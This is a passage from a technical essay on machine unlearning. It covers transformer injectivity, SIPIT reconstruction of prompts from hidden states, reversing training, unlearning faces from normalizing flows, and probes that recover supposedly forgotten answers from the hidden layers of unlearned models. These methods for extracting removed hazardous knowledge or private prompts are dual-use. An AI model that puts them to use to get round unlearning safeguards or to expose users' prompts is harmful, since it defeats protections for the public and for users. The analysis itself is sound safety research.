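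Neither team set out to remove knowledge from a model, but their results bear on whether reversibility hinders removal. Making SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion weights, reversible lowered its score on the MMLU exam from 50.4% to 49.0%. Its virology score fell from 48.8% to 46.4%, which is within the margin of error for 166 questions, and its computer security score stayed at 62%. The conversion therefore left the model's knowledge roughly as it was, whereas RMU had sharply cut a model's scores on those same two sections.

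Reversibility also does not prevent the weights from changing. Fine-tuning the Qwen model in its reversible form raised its score on a test of school mathematics from 61.2% to 75.1%, compared with 74.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU make the same kind of weight updates, with a different objective.

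## The proof that ordinary language models preserve their prompts

The reversible models in the last section keep their inputs because engineers designed them to. Ordinary transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, aren't designed to do this, but Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost never end up in the same hidden state. Many researchers had assumed that they could, because some parts of a transformer clearly lose information. Layer normalisation, for example, rescales each list of numbers to a standard size, so a list and its double give almost the same output.

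A map can lose information and still keep certain inputs distinct. For example, casting a room's shadow onto its floor merges all the points along each ray of light. But if a few dozen pinheads hang in the room and the light comes from a random direction, no two of their shadows will coincide, because that would require the light to run exactly along the line between two pinheads. Possible prompts are like the pinheads in that there are finitely many of them, since a model has a fixed vocabulary and a limit on length. The model's random starting weights correspond to the direction of the light.

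### The theorem

The theorem concerns the final layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which the model uses to predict the next token. Write $r(s;\theta)$ for this state when the prompt is $s$ and the weights are $\theta$, and $\theta_T$ for the weights after $T$ steps of training. Then

$$\Pr\big[\,r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)\ \text{for all prompts } s \neq s'\,\big] = 1,$$

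where the probability is over the random draw of the starting weights.

The proof's assumptions are mild. Each token may draw only on itself and earlier tokens, as in nearly all chatbots. Each hidden state must contain at least four numbers, each layer must have at least one attention unit, called a head, and the nonlinear functions must be smooth in a sense explained below. The starting weights must come from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve. Training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps on the usual next-token loss, with step sizes between 0 and 1. The proof holds for any training examples, even ones chosen by an adversary.

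### Why collisions have probability zero

Two prompts collide if they give exactly the same last hidden state. For any two prompts $s$ and $s'$, let

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2,$$

which is zero exactly when they collide.

The proof relies on a property of real-analytic functions, which match a power series near every point. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so is a transformer built from such pieces. If a real-analytic function isn't zero everywhere, the set on which it is zero has measure zero, such as scattered points or a thin surface, so random starting weights will miss it. ReLU is not real-analytic, because it is zero for every negative number but not everywhere.

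We therefore need to find only one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If they end in different tokens, we can set every layer's weights to zero, so that each layer passes its input on unchanged, and give the two tokens different starting vectors. If the prompts differ only in length, we can keep the layers at zero and give the two final positions different position vectors. If they differ only at some earlier token, we can set one attention head so that the last token draws almost entirely on the first place where the prompts differ. In each case $h$ is positive for at least one setting, so its zeros have measure zero. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the union of these sets of zeros also has measure zero.

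This covers random weights, but training might move the weights to values where two prompts collide. For example, a model might have one weight $w$, with one prompt producing the state $w$ and another producing $w^2$. The prompts collide only at $w = 0$ and $w = 1$. If training minimises $\tfrac12 w^2$, the gradient is $w$. With a step size of 1, the first step takes every $w$ to $w - w = 0$, so every starting weight ends in a collision. With a step size of ½, the first step takes $w$ to $w/2$, so only the starting weights 0 and 2 lead to a collision after one step, and a random draw won't hit either.

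A gradient step causes trouble only if it flattens a whole region of possible weights, as the step size of 1 did here. To rule this out, Nikolaou and colleagues look at the determinant of the step's matrix of derivatives, which measures how much the step stretches or shrinks small volumes. The determinant is also real-analytic, so a single setting where it isn't zero is enough. When all the weights are zero, it equals

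$$(1 - \eta^2 \lVert q\rVert^2)^d,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $d$ is the width of the hidden state, and $q$ is the difference between equal probabilities for all tokens and the target probabilities. Since the length of $q$ is below 1, the determinant is positive for every step size between 0 and 1. Outside a set of measure zero, a training step therefore bends and stretches the space of weights without flattening it. The chance of ending in a collision stays at zero after any finite number of steps.

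Someone who sets the weights by hand can still force a collision, for instance by giving two tokens the same starting vector. A follow-up paper, *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, November 2025), extends the theorem to every layer, to the popular optimiser Adam, and to training with random noise. The extension doesn't cover training that clips gradients at a hard limit or updates the weights at low precision, and developers often do both.

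### Recovering the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also turned the theorem into an algorithm, SIPIT, that reconstructs a prompt from hidden states. It requires the model's weights and the hidden state at every position in one layer. Suppose the vocabulary is "a", "b" and "c", and the prompt is "a b". SIPIT first runs the model on each token alone. Only "a" gives the first hidden state, so the first token is "a". SIPIT then runs the model on "a a", "a b" and "a c". Only "a b" gives the second hidden state, so the second token is "b".

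The hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the method can find the tokens one at a time, with at most six trials in this example. For a 20-token prompt from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, it needs at most about a million trials, although there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts. To save time, SIPIT uses gradients to estimate the vector of the missing token, then tries the tokens whose vectors are closest to that estimate.

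On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, including the tenth that were random strings. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with 65 minutes when it tried tokens in random order. It also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token.

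In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) ran the released SIPIT code on 100 other ten-token prompts, again with GPT-2, and recovered them all. Their own variant, which delays choosing a token until the end of each search, recovered 67% of prompts exactly, and 97.5% when it searched longer and checked 10,000 candidate tokens instead of 2,000. Most of its mistakes involved common short words, whose vectors lie close together. The hidden states still contained the answer in those cases, and the mistakes were easy to detect because the wrong token didn't reproduce the observed hidden state.

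According to the theorem, the last hidden state alone identifies the whole prompt, but SIPIT can't recover the prompt from that state alone. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for doing so to future work. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) gives a short argument that extends the theorem to the model's output probabilities under the same assumptions, so these also identify the prompt in theory.

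### How far apart the hidden states lie

A theorem that rules out exact collisions still allows hidden states to be almost identical. Nikolaou and colleagues ran 100,000 texts, including encyclopedia articles, web pages and computer code, through several open models. They compared the last hidden states of every pair of texts, about 5 billion comparisons, and found no collisions at a threshold of 0.000001. The closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.62 apart in its last layer. They then took the ten texts with the closest hidden states and extended each with every token in the vocabulary in turn. For Gemma3-1B this produced 343 billion pairs, again with no collisions.

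Rounding the weights didn't produce collisions either. With weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits, the smallest distance in the last layer grew by a factor of 1.5 to 5 across the three models compared. The paper describes this as more than doubling, but two of the 4-bit figures fall short of that. The theorem doesn't apply to rounded weights, because the possible values form a set of measure zero.

Rounding the hidden states themselves is more destructive. If the closest two states are a distance $m$ apart, no two states can become identical when rounding moves each by less than $m/2$. Rounding a state's $d$ numbers to multiples of $\delta$ moves it by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$, so a rounding step below $m/\sqrt{d}$ can't cause a collision. von Strauss tested rounding on models from the Llama and Qwen families. Rounding hidden states to 8 bits caused no collisions, but rounding them to 4 bits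 caused 1,713 pairs of texts to collide in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in its deeper layers. von Strauss set $\delta$ based on the largest number in each layer, so a few extreme values may have made the rounding coarser than necessary.

von Strauss also measured distances relative to the average length of a hidden state, since the states grow larger in later layers. These relative distances stayed roughly constant from layer to layer. In longer texts, changing one token moved the hidden state less in the hardest cases. In a small GPT-2 model trained from scratch, 99% of texts stayed at least about a fifth of the average length away from their nearest neighbour, with no clear trend during training.

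Adding noise to the hidden states can hide a prompt, but it also makes the model less useful. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) trained a decoder that recovered 94% of text fragments exactly from GPT-2's clean hidden states. It recovered none after Bell added noise that was strongest in the hidden-state numbers with the least effect on the model's predictions. Bell also tested 1,536 kinds of noise on single hidden states, and none gave even moderate privacy while keeping the model moderately useful.

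The proof also assumes that weights and hidden states are real numbers with infinitely many digits. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues point out in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* that actual transformers work with a finite number of bits. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. A token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 carries up to 17 bits, so prompts longer than about 3,900 tokens outnumber the possible hidden states. The model accepts prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so some of them must share a hidden state. Most of these prompts are gibberish, and tests on real text are unlikely to find such a collision. SIPIT avoids the problem because each new token comes with its own hidden state.

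### What injectivity doesn't show

Nikolaou and colleagues did not study unlearning, so the consequences for it are inferences from their theorem.

The theorem holds for $T = 0$, that is, for random weights before training. Such a model has learned nothing about viruses, yet it maps every prompt to a different hidden state. Recovering a question about viruses from a model's hidden states is therefore no evidence that the model can answer it. Injectivity also doesn't guarantee that a practical decoder can recover the prompt. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) found that a trained decoder recovered only about 5% of a 512-token text from the last hidden state, whether or not the model had been trained.

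A model stays injective after unlearning by gradient steps, as long as the steps satisfy the same conditions as ordinary training. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the gradient, but this doesn't change the determinant at zero weights, which depends only on the square of the step size. NPO and RMU use other losses that also involve a frozen copy of the original model, so someone would have to check the condition for them separately. If it holds, RMU won't merge the hidden states of hazardous texts in any finite number of steps. The original model, the unlearned model and a reference model that never saw the forget set should then all be injective, so we can't use injectivity to tell them apart.

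The theorem also concerns prompts, not training data, a distinction Nikolaou and colleagues draw when they discuss privacy law. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a language model's weights are not personal data, because training turns the original text into abstract mathematical form. They reply that this analysis covers training data in the weights but not hidden states, which preserve the user's exact words. They conclude that companies should protect any hidden states they store in the same way as the prompts.

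### Can anyone run unlearning backwards?

Whether unlearning preserves information about the old weights is a separate question. Erasing row 5 of the toy table destroyed that information, because every possible code became the same blank. Gradient-based unlearning instead shifts the weights slightly at each step. If each step were injective, meaning that different old weights always led to different new ones, the unlearned weights would still contain all the information in the originals, in scrambled form.

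The proof of the theorem shows only that a gradient step is locally invertible almost everywhere, meaning it keeps nearby settings of the weights apart but may merge distant ones. A gradient step has the form $\theta' = \theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$ and, like a residual layer, need not be injective. For example, for a single weight, the loss $L(\theta) = (\theta^2-1)^2/4$ has gradient $\theta^3 - \theta$. With a step size of ⅓, a weight of 2 has gradient 6 and moves to $2 - 2 = 0$. A weight of −2 has gradient −6 and also moves to 0. A weight of 0 has gradient zero and stays there. All three starting weights end at the same place, although the step is locally invertible at each of them.

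Small enough steps can't merge two settings. Suppose the gradients at any two points differ by at most $M$ times the distance between the points, and $\eta M$ is less than 1. Two settings merge only if their updates differ by exactly the distance between the settings, but these updates differ by less. A language model's loss has no such limit $M$ over all possible weights, though one may hold in the region a particular unlearning run passes through. Even where settings merge, little information may be lost. In the example, anyone who knows the new weight and the loss can narrow the old weight to three candidates, which leaves at most 1.6 bits of uncertainty.

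To go back one step, we need to solve $\theta = \theta' + \eta\nabla L(\theta)$ for the old weights $\theta$ by guessing and refining, as RevFFN does for hidden states. Computing the gradient requires the loss and the exact batch of forget and retain examples used at that step. Reversing a whole run requires every batch in the right order, every step size, and arithmetic without rounding errors. Someone who only downloads the unlearned weights has none of this. The developer might have the full record, but probably has the original weights too. Someone who has the forget set already has the hazardous material and can train the model on it directly.

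The need for exact arithmetic is a serious obstacle. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, wanted to run training backwards in order to tune its settings without storing all the intermediate weights. They used gradient descent with momentum, which keeps a running average of past gradients called the velocity. With $w$ for the weights, $v$ for the velocity and $g$ for the gradient, a step is

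$$v_{t+1} = \gamma v_t - (1-\gamma)\,g(w_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha v_{t+1},$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\gamma$, a number below 1, sets how quickly old gradients fade. This has the same structure as the reversible block, with the weights and the velocity in place of the two halves, so we can undo it in the same way:

$$w_t = w_{t+1} - \alpha v_{t+1}, \qquad v_t = \frac{v_{t+1} + (1-\gamma)\,g(w_t)}{\gamma}.$$

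In exact arithmetic, this method works for any loss, whereas plain gradient descent can turn two different sets of weights into the same set. But this method requires the final velocity, and developers who release a model usually publish only its weights.

Maclaurin and colleagues report that the reversal "fails utterly" on a real computer. Each multiplication by $\gamma$ shrinks the velocity, and the stored number loses its last digits. Reversing each step divides by $\gamma$, which magnifies the resulting errors. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error grows about 38,000-fold over 100 steps. They consider this loss of information unavoidable, since training that works well should lead many different starting weights to the same good solution.

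The toy table shows how the loss builds up. Suppose each unlearning step multiplies the code in row 5 by 0.9. After 100 steps, the 10,000 possible codes lie between 0 and 0.27 and are all still different. If the computer rounds the result to four decimal places, only about 2,700 values remain, so roughly four codes share each value and about 2 of the 13.3 bits are lost. After 200 steps, every code rounds to zero, and the table contains no information about the original code.

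Maclaurin and colleagues avoided the problem by storing the digits that would otherwise be lost. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this takes about 0.15 bits per weight at each step, about 200 times less than storing a full copy of the weights. But after about 210 steps, the saved digits take up as much space as one 32-bit copy of the original weights, so keeping the original model would be a better way to undo a longer unlearning run.

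Rounding is still not a reliable way to remove hazardous knowledge. It discards the last digits of every weight, regardless of what the weights encode, and a model can lose those digits and retain its knowledge. Rounding the weights more coarsely after unlearning can even restore removed knowledge, as a later section describes.

Adding random noise to the weights changes the answer, because even someone with exact arithmetic and a full record of the batches can't subtract noise they don't know. Suppose we add bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1 to row 5 after the 100 steps. Before the noise, the possible values have a standard deviation of only 0.077, so by a standard bound, at most $\tfrac12\log_2(1+0.077^2)$, or about 0.004 bits, of information about the code remains. The formal definition of unlearning, with its $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, allows for this kind of uncertainty.

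The noise must stay secret, however. Computers usually generate random numbers from a short seed, and anyone who keeps the seed can reproduce the noise and subtract it. Noise on every weight also damages harmless knowledge. Von Strauss's theorem allows for random noise in the updates, so the noise doesn't make the model less injective. In exact arithmetic, a model can lose almost all information about its old weights and still map every prompt to a different hidden state.

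## Removing a face from an invertible image generator

A network that preserves every input can still lose what it learned in training, at least in theory. In an early direct test, Malnick, Avidan and Fried tried to stop an invertible network from generating a particular person's face (*Taming Normalizing Flows*, 2024).

### Images, codes and exact likelihoods

A normalizing flow is an invertible network that turns a list of random numbers, called a code, into an image. Each number in the code is drawn from a bell curve, and the code has as many numbers as the image. Running the network backwards finds the code of any image.

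Because the map is invertible, we can calculate an image's likelihood exactly. Let $f$ be the map from codes to images and $p_Z$ the density of the codes. The change-of-variables formula gives the density of an image $x$:

$$p(x) = p_Z\big(f^{-1}(x)\big)\,\left|\det J_{f^{-1}}(x)\right|.$$

The first factor is the density of the image's code. The second, the determinant of the inverse map's matrix of derivatives, corrects for stretching. Where $f$ spreads a small region of codes over a larger region of images, each image has a lower probability density.

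Suppose an image is a single number and $f(z) = 2z$. The image 2 has the code 1, where the bell curve has a height of 0.242. The map doubles all distances, so we halve that height to get a density of 0.121. The chance of drawing any exact value is zero, but we can still compare images by their densities.

Designers of real flows choose layers whose determinants are easy to compute. The reversible block only adds to its input, so it doesn't change volumes and its factor is 1. Other layers rescale the numbers by known amounts. Training raises the likelihood of the training images. *Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) used this approach to generate realistic high-resolution faces, and Malnick and colleagues used the same design.

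### Making one face improbable

Malnick and colleagues trained a Glow model for 316 hours on more than 200,000 photographs of faces, each 128 pixels square. They then divided the photographs into a forget set, containing some pictures of one person, and a remember set, their name for the retain set.

The obvious method is to push down the likelihood of the forget set, as gradient ascent does. They found this unstable, because the loss could improve by making some already unlikely photographs even less likely while neglecting the others. They therefore gave every photograph the same target. Write $\ell(x) = -\log p(x)$, which is larger for less likely images, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of $\ell$ over the remember set. The distance of a photograph from its target, in standard deviations, is

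$$d(x) = \frac{\ell(x) - (\mu + 4\sigma)}{\sigma}.$$

The forget loss is the average of $S(\sigma^2 d(x)^2)$ over the forget set, where $S$ is an S-shaped function that caps the contribution of any one photograph. The loss is lowest when every photograph lies exactly four standard deviations beyond the mean, so training also pulls back any photograph that goes further. If $\ell$ follows a bell curve, as it roughly did here, photographs at that distance are among the least likely 0.0032%.

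The remember loss combines ordinary training on the remember set with a penalty for changing the distribution of $\ell$ over that set. This preserves the overall distribution, but the likelihood of an individual photograph can still change. Without the remember loss, the average number of bits needed to encode each number in an image rose from about 1 to 25.6, and the generated faces were much worse. With the full loss, the average stayed at about 1 bit.

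Training stopped once every photograph in the forget set was within 0.6 standard deviations of the target. This took 3 to 40 minutes and at most 800 steps.

Malnick and colleagues measured the effect with a photograph's likelihood quantile, the share of the remember set that is less likely than that photograph. A typical face has a quantile of about 0.5. The table gives the average drop in this quantile.

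| Photographs in the forget set | Drop for those photographs | Drop for other photographs of the same person | Drop for the most similar-looking people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | under 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 15 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

All the runs reached the target, so the photographs in the forget set ended with quantiles close to zero. Each photograph's drop therefore depends mainly on how likely the photograph was before unlearning.

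The procedure had a much weaker effect on unseen photographs, which show the same person but weren't used in the procedure. With one photograph in the forget set, it had almost no effect on them. With 15, their quantile fell by 0.12 from about 0.48, so more than a third of the remember set was still less likely than they were. Malnick and colleagues call this reduction significant, and it does seem specific to that person, since similar-looking people were barely affected. But the procedure suppressed the photographs in the forget set far more than it suppressed the person. Triantafillou and colleagues describe this gap between removing examples and removing the concept they illustrate.

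The procedure also works on broader categories. To make beardless faces rarer, Malnick and colleagues put all 135,779 beardless photographs, 83% of the training data, in the forget set. The share of beardless faces among the model's random outputs then fell as training continued. In similar experiments with hair colour and open mouths, a given code still produced recognisably the same person, with only the chosen attribute changed.

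### What the procedure removed

The forgotten face still has a code, which anyone with a photograph of it can find by running the network backwards. Running the network forwards from that code reproduces the photograph.

The one-number example shows how this fits with a large drop in likelihood. Suppose unlearning changes the map from $f(z) = 2z$ to $f(z) = z/2$. The image 2 now has the code 4, far out in the tail of the bell curve, and its density falls from 0.121 to 0.00027, a factor of about 450. But if we feed in the code 4, we still get exactly 2. (This crude change also makes images near zero more likely, a side effect that the remember loss is meant to prevent.)

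However, the network can do the same with a face it has never seen, so this is not evidence of a memory. Asim, Daniels and colleagues (2019), in *Invertible generative models for inverse problems*, point out that invertible generators have "zero representation error", meaning that every possible image has a code. They trained a Glow model on celebrity photographs, which include few people with beards, glasses or dark skin. It could still reconstruct such faces from incomplete measurements. Another type of generator, trained on the same kind of photographs, removed one man's beard and glasses when reconstructing his face.

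A code also fully specifies its image. Each face here consists of 49,152 numbers, as does its code, so supplying the right code means supplying the whole picture in another form, and even an untrained flow would return the image when given the right code.

A failed reconstruction would not prove forgetting either, because rounding errors can also cause one. In *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020) ran a Glow model forwards and backwards on unfamiliar pictures. The error became infinite for 37% of the pictures of textures and 25% of the pictures of places. Their model multiplied numbers as well as adding to them, which made it prone to the same rounding errors as attempts to run training backwards. Malnick and colleagues used a model whose reversible blocks only add, which is more stable.

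A flow shows what it has learned from its training images when it has to generate something new. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) used a flow trained on celebrity faces to encode other pictures, including photographs of house numbers. They replaced the part of each code that corresponds to the middle of the picture with random numbers, then ran the flow forwards. The surroundings came back almost perfectly, and a face appeared in the middle. The flow could represent a house number because it was invertible, but its training led it to fill the gap with a face.

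The same study shows that likelihood does not reliably predict what a flow will generate. A flow trained on pictures of clothing gives higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing. Kirichenko and colleagues traced this to the layers, which give an image a high likelihood if they can predict some of its pixels from the others. They predict pixels largely by copying the colours of neighbouring ones, which works for almost any smooth picture. Much of what the weights hold is therefore general knowledge about images, not information about particular images.

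A flow can assign an image a high likelihood and still almost never draw it. In high dimensions, a region can have a high density but be so small that random codes almost never land in it. For example, the most likely code is all zeros, at the centre of the distribution, but a random code of 49,152 numbers nearly always lies at a distance of about 222 from the centre. The results for individual people are likelihoods of particular photographs, so they don't measure how often the generator now produces a recognisable picture of each person. The counts of beardless faces are more direct evidence of what the generator produces.

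Kirichenko and colleagues also trained flows to give one set of images a high likelihood and another a low one. The flows clearly separated the two sets, but the change didn't extend to other sets. For example, a flow that learned to give celebrity faces a low likelihood still gave house numbers about the same likelihood as its training images. Malnick and colleagues' weak results on unseen photographs fit this pattern, although they concern one person's pictures rather than whole datasets.

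So the method changed the density that the network assigns to certain photographs. Malnick and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "forgetting" does not strictly fit their method, which de-emphasises some images and preserves the emphasis on others. They also say that it changes a model's behaviour whether or not the images were in the training set. They applied it to 15 photographs of someone who was not in the training data, so the network had no memory of that person to remove. The quantile of that person's other photographs still fell by 0.23, more than for people in the training data.

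The classical standard for unlearning, which is to match a model trained without the 15 photographs, would also set a different target. That model would presumably give them fairly ordinary likelihoods, because it would have learned about faces from the other photographs. The edited network instead places them among the least likely 3 in 100,000. This could expose the removal, since anyone with the network and a photograph of the person could compute the photograph's likelihood and notice that it was abnormally low.

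A better test of whether an image is still within reach considers how likely its code is, as well as whether one exists. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) applied this test to Stable Diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture over many small steps. They examined nine published methods for erasing concepts such as churches or Van Gogh's style. For each erased concept, they took pictures of it, searched for starting noise that would make the edited model produce them, and obtained close copies.

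They then compared the likelihood of this noise with the likelihood of the noise for ordinary photographs. Their score is 1 if pictures of the erased concept are no harder to reach than ordinary ones, and their illustrative example of thorough erasure scores 43. The highest score for any method and concept was 2.49. The methods had made it harder to generate a church from a text prompt, but had done little to make pictures of churches improbable.

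Even this doesn't show that the weights retain something specific about churches. Rusanovsky and colleagues count anything a model can generate with reasonable likelihood as a memory, including images it could produce by generalising from others. To settle the question, they would need to run the same test on a model trained without churches.

### Unlearning that can run in reverse

*ContinualFlow* is a method its designers can deliberately reverse. It builds on flow matching, in which a network learns to move points gradually from one distribution to another, such as from random noise to images. During training, the network receives a point $x_t$ on the line between a sampled starting point $x_0$ and a sampled end point $x_1$, and learns to output the direction of travel, $x_1 - x_0$.

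Simone, Bacciu and Ma (2025), in *ContinualFlow*, add a weight to each example. They use a scoring function $F$, called an energy, which is high for unwanted images. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda F(x_1)}}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(t,x_t) - (x_1-x_0)\big\rVert^2\right],$$

where $v_\theta$ is the network and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the suppression. Both $x_0$ and $x_1$ come from a source distribution, such as the original generator's output. Examples that end in an unwanted image get a weight near zero, so the network learns to steer elsewhere. Simone and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to training towards a new distribution, in which the density of every image is its old density multiplied by its weight and then rescaled.

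The researchers started with a generator of handwritten digits and used an energy function that penalised odd digits. Afterwards, a classifier labelled 0.05% of the generated digits as odd, compared with 0.5% for a generator trained from scratch on even digits. The method did worse on small photographs of cars and aeroplanes, where about 17% of its outputs were in the unwanted class, compared with 11% after retraining.

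Simone and colleagues then reversed the energy, so that it penalised even digits, and applied the method again. The odd digits came back, even though the method no longer used any of the original examples of them.

Reweighting a generator's output can be undone as long as no weight is zero. Suppose a generator produces odd and even digits equally often, and we give even digits a weight of 0.99 and odd digits a weight of 0.01. The new generator produces 99% even digits. If we swap the weights and apply them to this new generator, both kinds end up with the same total weight, $0.99 \times 0.01$, so it produces them equally often again. If we apply the swapped weights to the original generator, we get 99% odd digits. But if the first weight for odd digits had been zero, no reweighting of the new generator's output could have restored them.

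Reweighting can change the proportions of digits in the source distribution, but it can't add a kind of digit that is missing. The recovered digits must therefore have come from that distribution, and the energy was used to select which ones to restore. The recovery didn't need the original examples, but it did need more than the unlearned weights.

This kind of reversibility comes from the unlearning method and doesn't require a reversible network. In the image experiments, Simone and colleagues first compressed each picture into a short code, which for photographs replaced 3,072 numbers with 64. Compression discards information, so the whole system can't recover every possible picture, but they could still reverse the unlearning. Conversely, a reversible block stays reversible even after its weights are permanently overwritten.

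Recovery depends on what the person attempting it must supply. Malnick and colleagues' procedure can also raise the likelihood of chosen images, but restoring a particular face this way requires photographs of it. ContinualFlow needs only the energy and a source that still contains the unwanted images. Simone and colleagues see this as an advantage for audits and for controlling access to sensitive data. A developer trying to remove hazardous knowledge would have to keep attackers from obtaining that source, which may be the original model.

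## Reading forgotten answers from the hidden layers of language models

An unlearned language model may resemble the toy network with the blanking rule, which printed nothing for question 5 but still had the code in its table. Researchers can't look up an answer in a language model's weights as they could in that table, so they search the hidden states that the weights produce. If a model has only stopped printing an answer, a probe may still find it in an earlier layer. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, report that probing recovers answers for almost every unlearning method they tried.

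### A decoder for every layer

A language model's output layer turns the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For each of the other layers, Reisizadeh and colleagues copied the unlearned model's output layer and trained the copy to produce forgotten answers from that layer's hidden states, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They trained each copy on 80% of the forget set and tested it on the other 20%, where it generated each answer token by token.

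The WMDP team's earlier probes only had to pick one of four options, and they did little better than chance on a model unlearned with RMU. The new probes are also simple, since each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. But Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that unlearning can scramble the ranking of four options while leaving the answer readable as free text.

Reisizadeh and colleagues used three benchmarks. They took 400 questions about 20 invented authors from TOFU, and a separate model judged whether each generated answer implied the true one. MUSE-News, from *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), contains BBC articles collected after August 2023 and questions GPT-4 wrote about them. The tests were to continue 100 articles word for word and to answer 100 questions. Reisizadeh and colleagues removed the four options from WMDP's biology questions and had a language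 model grade the free-form answers.

On TOFU, the hidden layers leaked more than the output did for almost every unlearning method. On MUSE-News, models reproduced almost nothing of the articles after unlearning with NPO, scoring 0.3 compared with the original model's 56.3, but probes still recovered substantial passages from several layers. On the biology questions, NPO and two related methods lowered the answers' grades nearly to the bottom of the scale, but the probes again recovered much more.

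The probes also changed the ranking of methods. RMU had lowered multiple-choice accuracy on the biology questions much further than NPO, but when the probes wrote out the answers, they recovered substantially more knowledge after RMU than after NPO.

One of the news questions was what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004, but a probe at layer 28 of 32 produced the correct answer, 2005. Probes also produced the correct answer after unlearning with two other methods.

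### How an output layer can ignore an answer

The probabilities of the next token depend only on the differences between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, $(1, s)$, where $s$ is 1 if the correct answer is 2005 and −1 if it is 2004. Suppose also that the output layer gives its three tokens the scores

$$1 + 2s, \qquad 2s, \qquad -1 + 2s.$$

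The probabilities are then 67%, 24% and 9% for either value of $s$. If the two years are equally likely, the hidden state contains one bit of information about the answer, while the printed token contains none. A new output layer that used $s$ as the score for "2005" and $-s$ as the score for "2004" would always give the right year the higher score.

Reisizadeh and colleagues call a direction $v$ in the space of hidden states $\varepsilon$-insensitive if moving one unit along it changes all the scores by the same amount, to within $\varepsilon$. Approximately insensitive directions are easier to find than exactly insensitive ones, the special case where $\varepsilon = 0$. In Llama 2 7B, the model they used for the news articles, an exact one would have to change 32,000 scores by the same amount with only 4,096 numbers to adjust. RMU never changes the output layer, so it must hide answers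 another way, for instance by stopping the later layers from passing them on.

Their Theorem 1 is meant to show that the output can reveal nothing while the hidden state retains as much as we like. Let $C$ be the context, meaning the prompt and the answer so far, $S$ the meaning of the correct answer, $R$ the last hidden state and $Z$ the printed token. They write

$$R = r_0 + (\mu_S + \zeta)\,v + \xi.$$

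Here $r_0$ is the average hidden state, and $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ of the states whose answer is $S$. The remaining variation along $v$ is $\zeta$, and $\xi$ is everything at right angles to $v$. They assume that $\zeta$ follows a bell curve with variance $\tau^2$, and that $\zeta$ and $\xi$ are independent of $C$ and $S$. From this they derive

$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac12\log\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z\mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S),$$

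where $N(\mu_S)$, the entropy power, measures how widely $\mu_S$ is spread. Making $\varepsilon$ small reduces the bound on the output and leaves the bound on the hidden state alone.

No ordinary language model can satisfy these assumptions. Its hidden state is a fixed function of the context, as Reisizadeh and colleagues say, so $C$ and $S$ together determine both $\zeta$ and $\xi$. A quantity that $C$ and $S$ determine can be independent of them only if it never varies, and $\zeta$ is supposed to vary. Their Appendix D, which derives the decomposition, doesn't resolve this contradiction, because it splits the hidden state into a part along $v$ and a part perpendicular to it without introducing any noise. Adding random noise to the hidden states would remove the contradiction only if all contexts with the same answer gave the same state before the noise, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved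 that different prompts almost never do.

The bounds would be of little use in any case. Once the context is fixed, the model's output depends only on the random choice of tokens, so $I(S;Z\mid C)$ is zero for every model, including an original model that outputs the answer. The bound on the hidden state fails for a different reason. Answers are strings of tokens, so $\mu_S$ can take only countably many values and its entropy power is zero. The bound then reduces to $I(S;R) \ge 0$, which is always true.

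The general conclusion still holds, because the example with $(1, s)$ establishes it without the theorem. When a model doesn't output an answer, its hidden state may still contain it. We need experiments to find out how much real models leak, and the choice of measure in those experiments causes a deeper difficulty.

### Every injective model contains the answer

In the toy network, the hidden state had full mutual information with the correct code even after row 5 was erased. The same problem affects probes of language models. Suppose we draw one of the 400 TOFU questions at random, and all the answers differ. The hidden state of any injective model then has $\log_2 400$, or about 8.6 bits, of mutual information with the answer, even if the model never learned the answer.

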